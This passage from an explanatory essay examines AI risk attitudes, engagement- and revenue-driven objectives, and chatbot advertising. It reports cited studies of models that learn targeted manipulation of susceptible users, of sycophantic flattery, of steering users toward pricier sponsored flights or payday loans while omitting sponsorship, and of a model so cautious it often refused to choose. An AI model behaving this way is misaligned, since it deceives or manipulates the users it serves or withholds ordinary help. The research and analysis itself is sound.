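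2. A person who faces such a choice once may reasonably take the cautious option, even if all lives count equally.
3. A designer or regulator settles many such choices at once.
4. Over enough independent choices, the option with the better average is almost certain to do better in total, so a party settling them all would be unreasonable to refuse it.

No single design therefore suits both parties. Unlike the drivers in the bypass network, who could all gain from taking turns, the people in these cases have nothing to coordinate, because one rescue centre's choice does not change the odds at another.

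### Whether caution in a single case is a mistake

Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that a person facing a choice only once ought to be risk neutral too. If so, the conflict disappears. Zhao treats each decision as part of a long series of all the risky moral choices that one person faces in a lifetime, or that people face collectively. Unless they are extraordinarily risk averse, people would want the option with the best average outcome to be chosen throughout the series. If what someone does today should follow the series they would prefer, they should choose that option today.

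The argument depends heavily on that "if". Zhao concedes that simply appealing to the long run begs the question, since a risk-averse person may give weight to even a small chance of a worse total. Zhao also accepts that a further principle must connect the series to the single choice. A coordinator who will face this dilemma only once can reasonably ask why rescues in other cities should decide it. Zhao also sets aside choices that violate moral constraints, including constraints on actively imposing risk on people, so the argument may not apply to the lane-changing case, where the car endangers somebody else by steering towards them.

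Evidence on framing is more damaging to Thoma's second premise. Zhao cites an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which a large majority preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving 600. When the same options were described by how many people would die, a large majority preferred the gamble. Thoma relies on considered judgement rather than first reactions, but she does not test whether people would still be cautious after seeing both descriptions.

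Her two cases also call for different amounts of caution. In a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which allows pure risk aversion, a gamble with two outcomes is worth

u(worse) + r(p)·(u(better) − u(worse))

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. Suppose r(p) = p². The chance of saving three people then counts for 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is less than one life for certain, so this person picks Accident 1. But the same person changes lanes. Staying in lane counts as a loss of 0.0060 lives and changing lanes as a loss of 0.0040. To prefer staying put, someone would have to greatly overweight tiny probabilities, or count two deaths as more than three times as bad as one. The rescue case is therefore much better support for the premise.

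Thoma offers a version of the rescue case in which caution looks even more reasonable, because the chance of saving the three is only 34%. Accident 2 still has the better average, at 1.02 lives, but this change weakens the case for the aggregate rule. Over 100 repetitions, always picking Accident 2 has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the cautious rule. It takes roughly 33,000 repetitions to bring that chance below 0.5%. When the averages are close, a designer with a few hundred rescue centres may never reach the near certainty that the fourth premise requires.

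People who refuse a gamble once but accept it many times are also accused of inconsistency. Thoma compares her cases with a 1963 example from the economist Paul Samuelson. Suppose a bet wins $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails, and someone would refuse it however rich or poor they were. If offered 100 of these bets, they should want to skip the last one whatever happened in the first 99. They should then skip the 99th for the same reason, and so on back to the first. An expected utility maximiser who always refuses one such bet must therefore refuse the set of 100, even though the chance of losing money overall is 6.7%, compared with 50% for a single bet. Thoma replies that nobody in her cases is inconsistent, because the coordinator faces one choice and the designer faces a hundred.

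### Risks that go wrong together

The fourth premise assumes that outcomes are independent, which is unlikely when copies of the same software make the choices. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every rescue centre uses a map with the same error, which makes all the riskier rescues fail. If the map is right, each succeeds with probability 5/9. A single rescue still has a 50% chance of success, and 100 of them still save 150 people on average. But the chance of saving fewer than 100 people rises from 0.04% to about 10%, and repeating the choice more times doesn't reduce it.

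In the extreme case, Manski's new disease, each treatment works for everyone or for no one, and the planner could be more cautious than the patients. The scale of a designer's decision is therefore a reason to be risk neutral only about the part of the risk that averages out. For errors shared by every copy, the designer has to decide how much risk to tolerate, much as the single coordinator does.

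Software can also link choices that used to be separate. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that automated systems are often fast, numerous and correlated, and gives the example of sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-frequency trading. A regulator could reduce the danger by having rescue centres use different software, though engineers who trained on the same data might still make the same mistakes.

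### Agreeing to the aggregate rule in advance

One reply to Thoma is that users might all agree beforehand to a rule that does better in total. She doubts this because the rule doesn't change any user's odds and merely replaces a cautious choice with a risky one, which a risk-averse user would not endorse. Her argument is right for a user who cares only about the outcome of their own single case, but agreeing would be rational in some circumstances.

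People can reduce their risk by sharing their winnings. Suppose 100 users each choose between £100 for certain and a 50% chance of £300, and they all agree to gamble and divide the winnings equally. Each user's expected share is £150, and the chance that anyone ends up with less than £100 is 0.04%, the same as in the rescue case. Almost any risk-averse person should agree to this, provided the gambles are independent and nobody can keep their own winnings. Without sharing, about half the users get nothing, however high the average is.

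Lives cannot be divided like this, but people may not know which position they will be in. Suppose the four accident victims had voted on the rule beforehand, when each was equally likely to be any one of them. If the team always goes to Accident 1, each has a 25% chance of rescue. If it always goes to Accident 2, each has a 75% chance of being there and, if there, a 50% chance of rescue, which is 37.5% overall. Risk aversion gives no reason to prefer the 25% chance, because each voter faces only two outcomes, rescue or death. By the same reasoning, each of the three people at risk in the lane-changing case has a 0.1% chance of dying if the car stays in lane and a 0.067% chance if it changes.

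This agreement ends when people know their own risks. Someone who lives alone in a remote area will usually be the only victim of an accident, so it would be rational for them to reject the aggregate rule, under which the team would never choose them over the group of three. Expected utility theory also doesn't account for how fairly a rule spreads risk, a separate problem that Thoma mentions but does not pursue. A lottery would give the lone victim some chance of rescue, but each time it sent the team to Accident 1, it would save half a life fewer on average.

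Users who often face the same kind of risk don't need an agreement with anyone, because their own results average out. Thoma accepts that risk neutrality may then suit them as individuals. But they have to survive the early losses. Someone with savings of $3,000 who repeatedly takes a bet with an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing $750 has a one-in-sixteen chance of losing everything in the first four bets.

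### Personal risk settings

A reader of Thoma's short summary for the London School of Economics also objected that if an individual could reasonably choose either accident, the designer cannot decide which one to program by taking the individual's perspective. Thoma's chapter suggests an answer, which is to let users set their own level of caution, just as some philosophers want users to choose a self-driving car's ethical settings.

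*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* compares two ways of matching an AI agent's attitude to risk to its user's. A proxy agent learns the user's attitude and copies it. An off-the-shelf tool comes in several versions with fixed risk profiles, and the user picks one after seeing how each has performed. The second approach is modelled on a table of investment portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab. In hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014, $10,000 grew to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio, with a worst loss of 14%, and to about $892,000 in the aggressive one, with a worst loss of 44%.

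A menu like this is more realistic than trying to copy the user's attitude to risk exactly. The same work finds that people's choices between hypothetical lotteries are poor predictors of their other choices, because the results change with the stakes, the probabilities and the context. Many people, for example, buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Asking people how willing they are to take risks in general is more reliable but gives only a rough answer, which may be enough to choose between three portfolios.

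The provider must still pick a setting for users whose attitudes to risk it does not know. Buchak's principle is to assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. In her example, a carpool driver finds that the back seat belts are broken. The driver would need the passengers' permission to drive without repairing them, but not to repair them and arrive late. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* objects that this principle counts the harm of exposing people to losses but overlooks that of depriving them of gains. An assistant that is too cautious harms an investor in the same kind of way as one that takes too much risk. The objection is strong for savings, where 40 years of excessive caution can be very expensive, and weaker when the bad outcome is an injury.

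Settings give the choice back to users, but users' choices can still lower the total number of people saved. If 40 of the 100 rescue centres select the cautious option, the expected total falls from 150 to 130, and a designer who offers the setting knows this in advance.

### When someone else bears the risk

In both of Thoma's cases, the people in danger are not the ones who would adjust the setting. A driver's preference for staying in lane moves the risk from two strangers in a car to one stranger on foot. Preventing a person from endangering others is not normally paternalism, though paternalism is the usual objection to a mandatory setting. Thoma raises this point in her talk, but she thinks a mandatory setting might still be somewhat paternalistic, because reasonable people differ in their attitudes to risk and the designer would be imposing one of them. She also recognises that this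 argument assumes the decision belongs to the user, which is what it needs to prove.

A user's caution can even endanger other people. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* describes a passenger so averse to being late that their self-driving car goes 30 miles an hour over the speed limit. Speeding fits the passenger's risk aversion but is reckless towards everyone else on the road.

Personal settings are therefore easiest to defend when the results affect only the user, as with most savings or a restaurant booking. When the results affect others, the agreement among possible victims is a better guide than the user's attitude to risk, and it favours the aggregate rule if people are about equally likely to be in each position. Thoma thinks the right answer may vary with the context. She adds that either answer makes it harder to share responsibility between users and designers.

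### How current models handle risk

Developers may be settling the question without considering it. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They measured the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount at which a model is indifferent between the two. For OpenAI's full-size models, it rose from 7.57 with GPT-4.1 to 9.49 with GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as fully risk neutral. Many of the newest models also treated choices involving different goods or legal constraints as the same calculation.

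Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more risk averse, and its answers varied more with the wording and layout of the question. Its successor, Opus 5.5, was so cautious that it often refused to choose. Models therefore do not automatically become risk neutral as they become more capable. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that certain models have a similar attitude to risk across simulated drone flights, medical triage and investment.

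Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, and they caution that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does when it acts for someone. If the pattern does carry over, it is a problem for users even under standard expected utility theory. They note that models often seem to treat the amount of a good as its utility. An assistant that did this with money would take the 50% chance of £300 for the user whose utility is the square root of wealth gained, even though the certain £100 would serve that user better.

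## Engagement and revenue as objectives

An assistant that treats an amount of money as the user's utility maximises a stand-in for what the user wants. Companies do the same with whole products when they choose what to build based on what they can measure, such as clicks, minutes of use, thumbs-up ratings or revenue.

### How an average picks the winner

Online companies often use A/B tests to choose between two versions of a product. They randomly assign users to each version, average a metric over each group, and release the version with the higher average if the gap is too large to attribute to chance. The average is an aggregate objective that gives every user in the test equal weight.

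Suppose the metric is satisfaction itself, and a change adds 1 point for 95 of every 100 users but takes 10 points from the other 5. The average effect is

(95 × 1 − 5 × 10) / 100 = +0.45

so the provider adopts the change. It passes the utilitarian test and fails the test of uplift, under which every type of user has to gain.

The provider may never notice the harm to the 5 users. Each person gets only one version, so nobody knows how they would have felt about the other. Suppose satisfaction varies between users with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each group has 100,000 users. A gap of 0.45 between the averages is then five times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) and looks like a clear success. The only trace of the harm in the overall figures is a slightly larger standard deviation, about 20.14 instead of 20.

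The harm is easy to find if the 5 users share a trait that the provider records and somebody thinks to compare users with that trait across the test groups. For example, if all 5 use screen readers, which read pages aloud to people who cannot see them, the test contains 5,000 such users in each group, and their loss of 10 points is 25 times its standard error.

Companies run many tests, so it also matters whether the same people keep losing. If a provider makes 20 changes like this one and each harms a different 5% of users, each user gains 19 points and loses 10, for a net gain of 9. If the same 5% lose every time, each of them loses 200 points while everyone else gains 20, and the average gain is still 9.

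In practice, those users would leave long before the twentieth change, which would raise the metric. If the 5 users in the original example leave before the provider surveys anyone, the measured average satisfaction rises by 1 instead of 0.45, assuming the 5 were about as satisfied as everyone else to begin with.

### Personalising for a company total

Satisfaction is hard to measure in every session, so many companies use time spent or revenue. A personalised system then chooses an output xᵢ for each user i to maximise

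M = m₁(x₁) + m₂(x₂) + … + mₙ(xₙ)

where mᵢ(xᵢ) is the number of minutes, or the amount of money, that the company gets from user i. The formula has the same shape as the sum of utilities, and each user still gets a different output.

For example, suppose user A would watch political arguments for 40 minutes, with a utility of 2, or gardening videos for 20 minutes, with a utility of 8. User B would watch celebrity gossip for 35 minutes, with a utility of 3, or lectures for 15 minutes, with a utility of 7. A feed that maximises viewing time shows A the arguments and B the gossip, for a total of 75 minutes and a combined utility of 5. Showing them the gardening videos and lectures would have produced 35 minutes of viewing and a combined utility of 15. Personalisation served A and B when the provider added up their utilities, but here it instead helps the company find what keeps each of them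 watching.

### Impulsive and reflective preferences

People often regret time they chose to spend. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain this using a model of users with inconsistent preferences. These users act partly on impulse, responding to whatever is on the screen, and partly on reflection, weighing the value of continuing against other uses of their time. The platform in the model tries to maximise users' utility but observes only their engagement.

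A simplified version shows the difficulty. Suppose a session contains n items worth watching on average, each with value v, and watching any item uses up time worth c. Once the worthwhile items run out, the reflective preference is to stop, but after each item there is a probability p that the impulsive preference wins and the user watches another. The impulsive preference therefore adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and

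expected utility = n·v − c·(n + p/(1 − p))

With v = 2 and c = 1, four versions of a feed compare as follows.

| Feed | Worthwhile items | p | Items watched | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More tempting | 10 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| Much more tempting | 10 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Better content | 19 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

The last two feeds hold users equally long, though one is worth 19 times as much to them. A provider that sees only the 19 items cannot tell which of the two it has built. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that a change to the content that raises engagement can make users happier or less happy, depending on the kind of change.

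The model also explains why people sometimes suddenly give up an app. In the example, utility falls below zero once p passes about 0.91, and users who think before opening the app then stop opening it. Every increase in p up to that point lengthened sessions, so the company's tests would have shown steady improvement until those users quit.

One objection is that the model measures users' welfare by what they want on reflection. Somebody who spends an evening on silly videos may have wanted to do that, and a company that overrules them for the sake of their deeper wishes is being paternalistic. The objection is weaker when users report regret or say they didn't want the items they clicked on. Researchers can ask users whether they wanted those items.

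### Twitter's engagement ranking

Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's algorithmic timeline with a chronological one in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. In February 2023, they recruited about 800 users of Twitter, now called X, and collected two sets of posts for each. One set held the top posts in the user's timeline as ranked by Twitter's algorithm, which favoured posts likely to attract engagement. The other held the newest posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then reported how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it, which gave the researchers a measure that didn't depend on clicks.

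Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological set, and 46% attacked the other political side, compared with 38%. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, but not its political posts. The ranking would therefore look successful if judged by an average over all posts, much as with the average of +0.45, even though it served people poorly on politics.

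The audit also counted how many appearances each account gained or lost among the first ten posts. Elon Musk, who owned the company, gained 1,236, more than eight times as many as the next account. Engagement alone may not explain a gap that large. Reuters lost 518 and the *New York Times* 394, though news organisations post so often that a chronological timeline favours them.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the posts by participants' stated preferences. This reduced anger and hostility, but it risked showing people fewer posts from the other political side. Stated preferences are a better guide than clicks to what users want for themselves, but they still leave out the effects on everyone else. The audit covered only X, over a short period soon after a change of owner, so the percentages may not describe the platform today.

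### Flattery from pooled feedback

Chatbot developers can ask users to rate answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A rating seems a better measure of utility than a click, but users give it immediately, often before they know whether the advice worked.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative answers. Even when only 2% of users did so, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. Further safety training, and using another model to filter out bad answers, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

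Here the model personalises its behaviour to raise an average rating. If manipulation raises the share of positive ratings from 50% to 90% among 2% of users, the overall share rises by only 0.8 percentage points. An inspector who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations, each with a different user, has a 13% chance of seeing none that involve an affected user. The users were simulated, so the experiment shows that the behaviour can arise in training but not that any commercial model has learned it.

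About half a year later, a cruder version of the problem reached the public when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. AI researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

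OpenAI released the new version because it scored well on standard evaluations and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test aimed specifically at sycophancy. The company later called the release the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block future releases even when A/B test results were favourable.

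In this episode, unlike in the 2024 experiment, the flattery was widespread, so it was obvious within days. A model that flattered only the most susceptible users would have produced far fewer complaints.

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that such failures are predictable. Training rewards whatever pleases the user at the end of a turn, and retention and usage targets encourage the same behaviour. Regret or progress towards a goal appears only weeks later, and someone has to follow up to detect it. The paper suggests that providers offer at least one optional mode trained and tested on long-term outcomes, in which users choose whether the assistant should carry out their requests, think along with them or challenge them.

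Making the mode optional partly addresses the worry about paternalism, but it would probably miss some of the people who need it most, since someone who enjoys constant agreement has little reason to switch that agreement off. Anderson and colleagues also observe that users complained both when assistants affirmed them too much and when the assistants later became colder, so no single setting was likely to satisfy everyone.

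### Advertising in chatbots

Advertising makes the conversation a source of revenue. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) collects the providers' own descriptions of their policies as of May 2026.

| Service | The provider's stated policy |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below answers for eligible users of the Free and Go plans; no influence on answers |
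| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, based on the whole conversation in that session |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some markets, within the AI summary |
| Meta AI | Conversations may shape the ads a person sees across Meta's services; no disclosed paid placement in answers |
| Perplexity | Product listings and purchases; advertisers cannot pay to appear among the related products |
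| Claude | No ads, and no influence from advertisers on answers |

OpenAI sells ChatGPT's ads by auction and weights bids by relevance. In the simplest auction of this kind, an ad's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance, so a $2 bid with a relevance of 0.9 scores 1.8 and beats a $3 bid with a relevance of 0.5, which scores 1.5. The winner pays just enough to stay ahead, about $1.67. The weighting protects users from the least relevant ads and OpenAI from showing ads that nobody clicks. Past chats can also influence which ads a user sees.

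According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI said in its February 2026 launch description that users could avoid the ads by upgrading to the Plus or Pro plan or by accepting fewer daily messages on the Free plan.

Placing ads below the answer allows the answer and the ads to have different objectives. The answer can serve the user, in line with OpenAI's published commitment not to optimise responses for revenue, while the ads earn money. The company still decides how many free messages users get and how many ads they see, and these decisions affect users too.

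Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, know of only one audit of ads in a deployed chatbot. It found that ChatGPT did keep them separate from the generated text. This confirms the layout, but whether advertisers influence the answers is a harder question. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference an intervention makes:

influence on product x = P(x | with the intervention) − P(x | without it)

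Here P is the probability that the system recommends the product or the user selects it. If a chatbot would normally recommend a certain hotel in 10% of its answers about Lisbon, and a commercial arrangement raises this to 25%, the influence is 15 percentage points. The definition also covers cases where a provider frames a whole category favourably, directs users towards a certain action, or shapes their tastes over many conversations. In these cases there may be no ad on the screen to label.

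Ordinary product tests could favour the least honest ad format. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot with no ads, one that wove unlabelled ads into its answers, or one that did so with a disclosure. Participants found the unlabelled version more credible and helpful than the version without ads. Those who saw the version with a disclosure found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive, though about half of them still noticed no ads. A company that released the version with the best average rating would choose the unlabelled ads. In the US, this would conflict with consumer law, since the Federal Trade Commission requires clear disclosure.

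Users and advertisers also have conflicting interests in where ads appear. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people compared answers that differed only in the position of an ad. They tended to prefer positions where the ad was less visible, and labelling it as sponsored shifted their preference towards the end of the answer. ChatGPT and Copilot put their ads at the end, but advertisers pay for people to notice their ads, so a company short of revenue has a reason to move them up.

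### When the sponsor's product costs more

Shopping and travel assistants have a sharper conflict, because recommending products is their job. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models as assistants for a flight-booking company. The company's instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour airlines that paid a commission. In the main experiment, each model chose between a cheaper flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

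Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, models recommended the more expensive flight to 64.1% of users whose messages suggested they were well off and to 48.6% of those who seemed disadvantaged.

Wu and colleagues describe the trade-off with a weighted sum:

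score = β·(V − c/w) + γ·(B + r·c)

The first bracket is the user's utility, where V is the value of the flight, c its price and w the user's wealth. The second is the company's, where B is its basic profit and r the commission rate. Suppose two equally good flights cost $300 and $600, basic profit is the same on both, and only the more expensive one pays a 20% commission. Choosing the more expensive flight earns the company an extra $120. It lowers utility by 0.3 for a traveller with $1,000 in wealth, but by only 0.003 for one with $100,000. With β = 1 and γ = 0.0005, the company's gain counts for 0.06, so the system offers the cheaper flight to the first traveller and the more expensive one to the second. The recommendations are personalised, and the weights determine how much of each user's interest the system will sacrifice for the company's profit.

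When the researchers fitted this formula to the models' choices, most models responded to the user's utility, but fewer responded consistently to the size of the commission. Most also recommended sponsored options at a high rate before either factor was taken into account. The models therefore mostly followed a vague instruction to favour sponsors, rather than carefully maximising the company's revenue, and some followed it less strictly for poorer users.

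In other experiments, users asked models to book a particular unsponsored flight. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in more than 80% of cases. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight. But when models mentioned the alternative, they left out its sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and its price 21% of the time.

The most serious case concerned payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. A user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the model had instructions to promote a lender when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the loans, while each of the other nine models tested did so at least 60% of the time.

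In their flight recommendations, the models can fairly be described as doing what their operator asked or, in Korinek and Balwit's terms, as directly aligned with the booking company. That does not excuse their behavior with the loans, where the instruction made the user's benefit a condition. It also does not explain why GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time after an instruction to consider only the customer's interests.

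The experiments tested models from 2025 or earlier and used instructions alone. A company could also train a model to favour sponsors, and the effects might be stronger or harder to see. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the tests with ten open-source models and two from OpenAI. When users asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-source models and to zero for OpenAI's. The models could evidently compare the flights properly, but this protection depends on users thinking to ask for a table.

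### Agents that shop on the user's behalf

When an AI agent makes the purchase itself, the sponsor only has to influence the agent. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?*, study the conflict by varying which party an AI shopping agent represents. It also cautions that, throughout this line of research, the product a model selects does not measure the utility a person gets from it. In a book-shopping experiment with human participants, for instance, a persuasive chatbot led people to choose sponsored books much more often, but they were not significantly less willing to keep their book instead of taking a dollar.

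Agents can also encounter ads on other companies' websites. In *CAVEAT* (2026), an agent running a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 always bought the best product for the user in a simulated shop without commercial pressure. When the shop put its preferred products in sponsored slots near the top of the page, the agent did so 63.3% of the time. Yet researchers at Columbia Business School found that agents chose a product less often when it carried a "Sponsored" label and nothing else changed. The two results are compatible if agents count the label against a product but give more weight to the prominent position that comes with it.

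Ads can reach an assistant even if its provider sells none. Agents call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software, and a tool's operator can put ads in its results. The practice is still rare. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues found evidence of ads on 0.57% of 101,363 open MCP endpoints. But only 9.3% of the ads they collected had an explicit sponsored label, and about two thirds of the links hid their destination. The user sees the ad, and any label it has, only if the model includes them in its response. An assistant might therefore faithfully pursue an individual objective and still pass on a recommendation that someone else paid for.

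### What ads and retention do for users

The best argument for advertising is that it covers the cost of giving access to users who don't subscribe. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) cites more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT and just over 50 million subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 18 users. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

Suppose a free assistant costs $3 a month per user to run and is worth $10 a month to someone who cannot afford a subscription. Ads bring in $4 a month per user and cost that person $1 in distraction and worse purchases. With ads, the user is $1 worse off than with a free assistant that has none, but $9 better off than with no assistant. The company cannot offer the free version at a profit without ads.

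In the economic model in *Monetizing Intelligence*, some users of the fully advertised plan are better off than they would be on a subscription-only platform, while users of the partly advertised and ad-free plans are worse off. In the model, the provider also has a reason to limit the quality of the free plan, because a better one reduces what subscribers will pay to avoid ads. Total welfare could rise or fall, depending on how many users gain or lose and by how much.

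Engagement can also track real value. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, cite a large field experiment in which personalised rankings gave shoppers substantially more value than a single list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. People also tend to return to services that help them, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot company has to weigh ad profits against losing users who come to distrust its recommendations.

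A company that looks far enough ahead may reject a change that raises revenue today. If each user brings in $4 a month and 5% leave every month, a user is worth 4/0.05, or $80, over time. Suppose more aggressive ads raise monthly revenue per user to $5 but raise departures to 7%. The user is then worth 5/0.07, or about $71, so the company should reject the change. In a one-month test, however, it would see a 25% rise in revenue per user and only two extra departures per hundred users.

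Retention protects users only from harm they can notice. A traveller who pays $600 without learning about the $300 flight may be content and come back next year. Retention can also count a success as a failure, since someone whose problem the assistant has solved may no longer need it.

A provider can keep engagement as a goal but rank it below the user's interests, as *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) suggests in its case for assistants with fiduciary duties. Uğurel and Yabe turn a similar idea into two rules for recommending places to go. One allows an outing only if the user is likely enough to gain from it after travel costs. The other allows it only if it is expected to be nearly as good as the user's best alternative. The system then recommends the most engaging option that passes, or nothing if none pass.

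For example, suppose a distant restaurant has a 60% chance of leaving the user 20 points better off and a 40% chance of leaving them 15 points worse off. The average outcome is a gain of 6 points, but a system that requires a 70% chance of benefit would not recommend the restaurant. Uğurel and Yabe have tested the rules only on simulated travellers, whose utilities the researchers knew. A real provider would have to estimate users' utilities and ask people afterwards whether the trip had been worth it.

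## What a single user can infer from the outputs

Someone who tries a recommended restaurant learns how much they like it, but not which other restaurants the system considered or why it ranked this one first. Users know their own inputs and outputs, and often have a fair idea of how much they benefited. They rarely know what options the system had, and almost never know what other users stood to gain or lose. They therefore have to infer the objective from the system's choice without knowing the alternatives.

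### Why almost any output fits both objectives

Economists call this kind of reasoning revealed preference. If someone takes a pear when they could have had an apple, they presumably prefer pears. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, point out that this inference fails when the observer doesn't know the options. If only pears were available, taking one doesn't show a preference for them. They study choices that people make for themselves, but the same difficulty arises when a system chooses for a user.

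Suppose user B from the earlier example receives output Z, which is worth 6 to B. An aggregate objective with equal weights and a shared output produces Z because Z has the highest total value. An individual objective also produces Z if output Y, worth 9 to B, was unavailable, or if the system wrongly predicted that Y would be worth only 5 to B. B receives Z in all three cases, so B can't tell from the output which objective the system has. User A can't tell from receiving X either, because both objectives could produce it.

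A user could infer more by knowing how many options the system considered. A result from Barseghyan and colleagues implies that if there are N options and the system picks the user's favourite from at least κ of them, the output must be among the user's top N − κ + 1. If a system with an individual objective is known to consider at least two of ten hotels, it could recommend any hotel except the user's least favourite. If it considers at least nine, it must recommend one of the user's top two. This assumes that the system predicts the user's preferences correctly.

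When Barseghyan and colleagues applied their method to car insurance, they knew every deductible (the part of a claim the customer pays) on offer. Even so, they could explain more than three quarters of households' choices only by assuming that the household had considered just some of the deductibles.

Watching the system for longer may not help a user infer its objective. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods for inferring goals from behaviour, describes how many reward functions can explain the same actions. The problem is worse when the system makes mistakes in pursuing its objective. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that nobody can infer an agent's reward from its behaviour without assuming something about how it plans, and that observing it in many tasks may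 not resolve the ambiguity. A poorly built app with an individual objective could therefore recommend the same routes as a well-built app with an aggregate one.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a more optimistic result for observers who can choose the environments in which an agent acts. If the agent always acts optimally, a few well-chosen environments can remove all the ambiguity that matters about its objective. But a driver cannot close a bridge, or change where thousands of other people are going, to see how the app responds. Researchers who control many accounts can change more of these conditions, so they can run stronger tests than a single user can.

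### Looking for a better option

A user can look for an option that was available, was in the system's data, and would have been better for them. For example, a driver can check the travel time on the main road, and a traveller can search for other flights. Finding a better option is evidence against an individual objective, but it does not show what the objective was. The system may have made a bad prediction, the fare may have fallen since, or the provider may have been testing something new. A good recommendation can also lead to a bad result, so the user needs to judge it by the information available to the system at the time.

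Chatbot users can ask for the alternatives. *Just Ask for a Table* tested a request for a comparison table and three other short additions to a flight request on its ten open-source models. Without any addition, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 46.9%.

| Addition to the request | Sponsored recommendations |
|---|---|
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% |
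| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

The prompt that asked for a table also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone worked almost as well as the full prompt. The table may therefore have added little to the quality of the recommendation, but it does let the user see the flight that the model would otherwise have passed over. It can only list flights available to the model. The model had the full list in the experiment, but a real assistant might use a search tool that never returned the cheapest flight.

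### Changing what is at stake for others

If the user's request, options and expected results all stay the same, an individual objective should give the same output no matter what other people stand to gain or lose. An output that changes when only other people's stakes change is therefore evidence of a different objective.

Wu and colleagues could estimate how models weighed travellers' interests against the booking company's because they had set the prices, the commission and the traveller's wealth. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by only a few percentage points, but raising the traveller's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. A traveller could discover the effect of wealth by making the same request while claiming to be richer or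 poorer, but could not test the effect of commission, which they can't change and usually don't know.

Events that change how a recommendation affects other people usually change the user's options too, so it can be hard to tell whose interests a new recommendation serves. When a concert ends near a tunnel, an app might send a driver another way to leave room for the crowd, or because the crowd is about to slow the tunnel down. A detour around a school at the end of the day is better evidence that the app is designed to account for other people's interests, but only if the driver knows that traffic outside the school is moving as fast as usual.

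Chatbots can also answer the same question differently each time, so a user would need about 100 answers with the commercial arrangement and 100 without it to reliably detect the 15-point rise in the earlier hotel example. A user could collect 200 answers in an afternoon, but would not know when the arrangement was in force.

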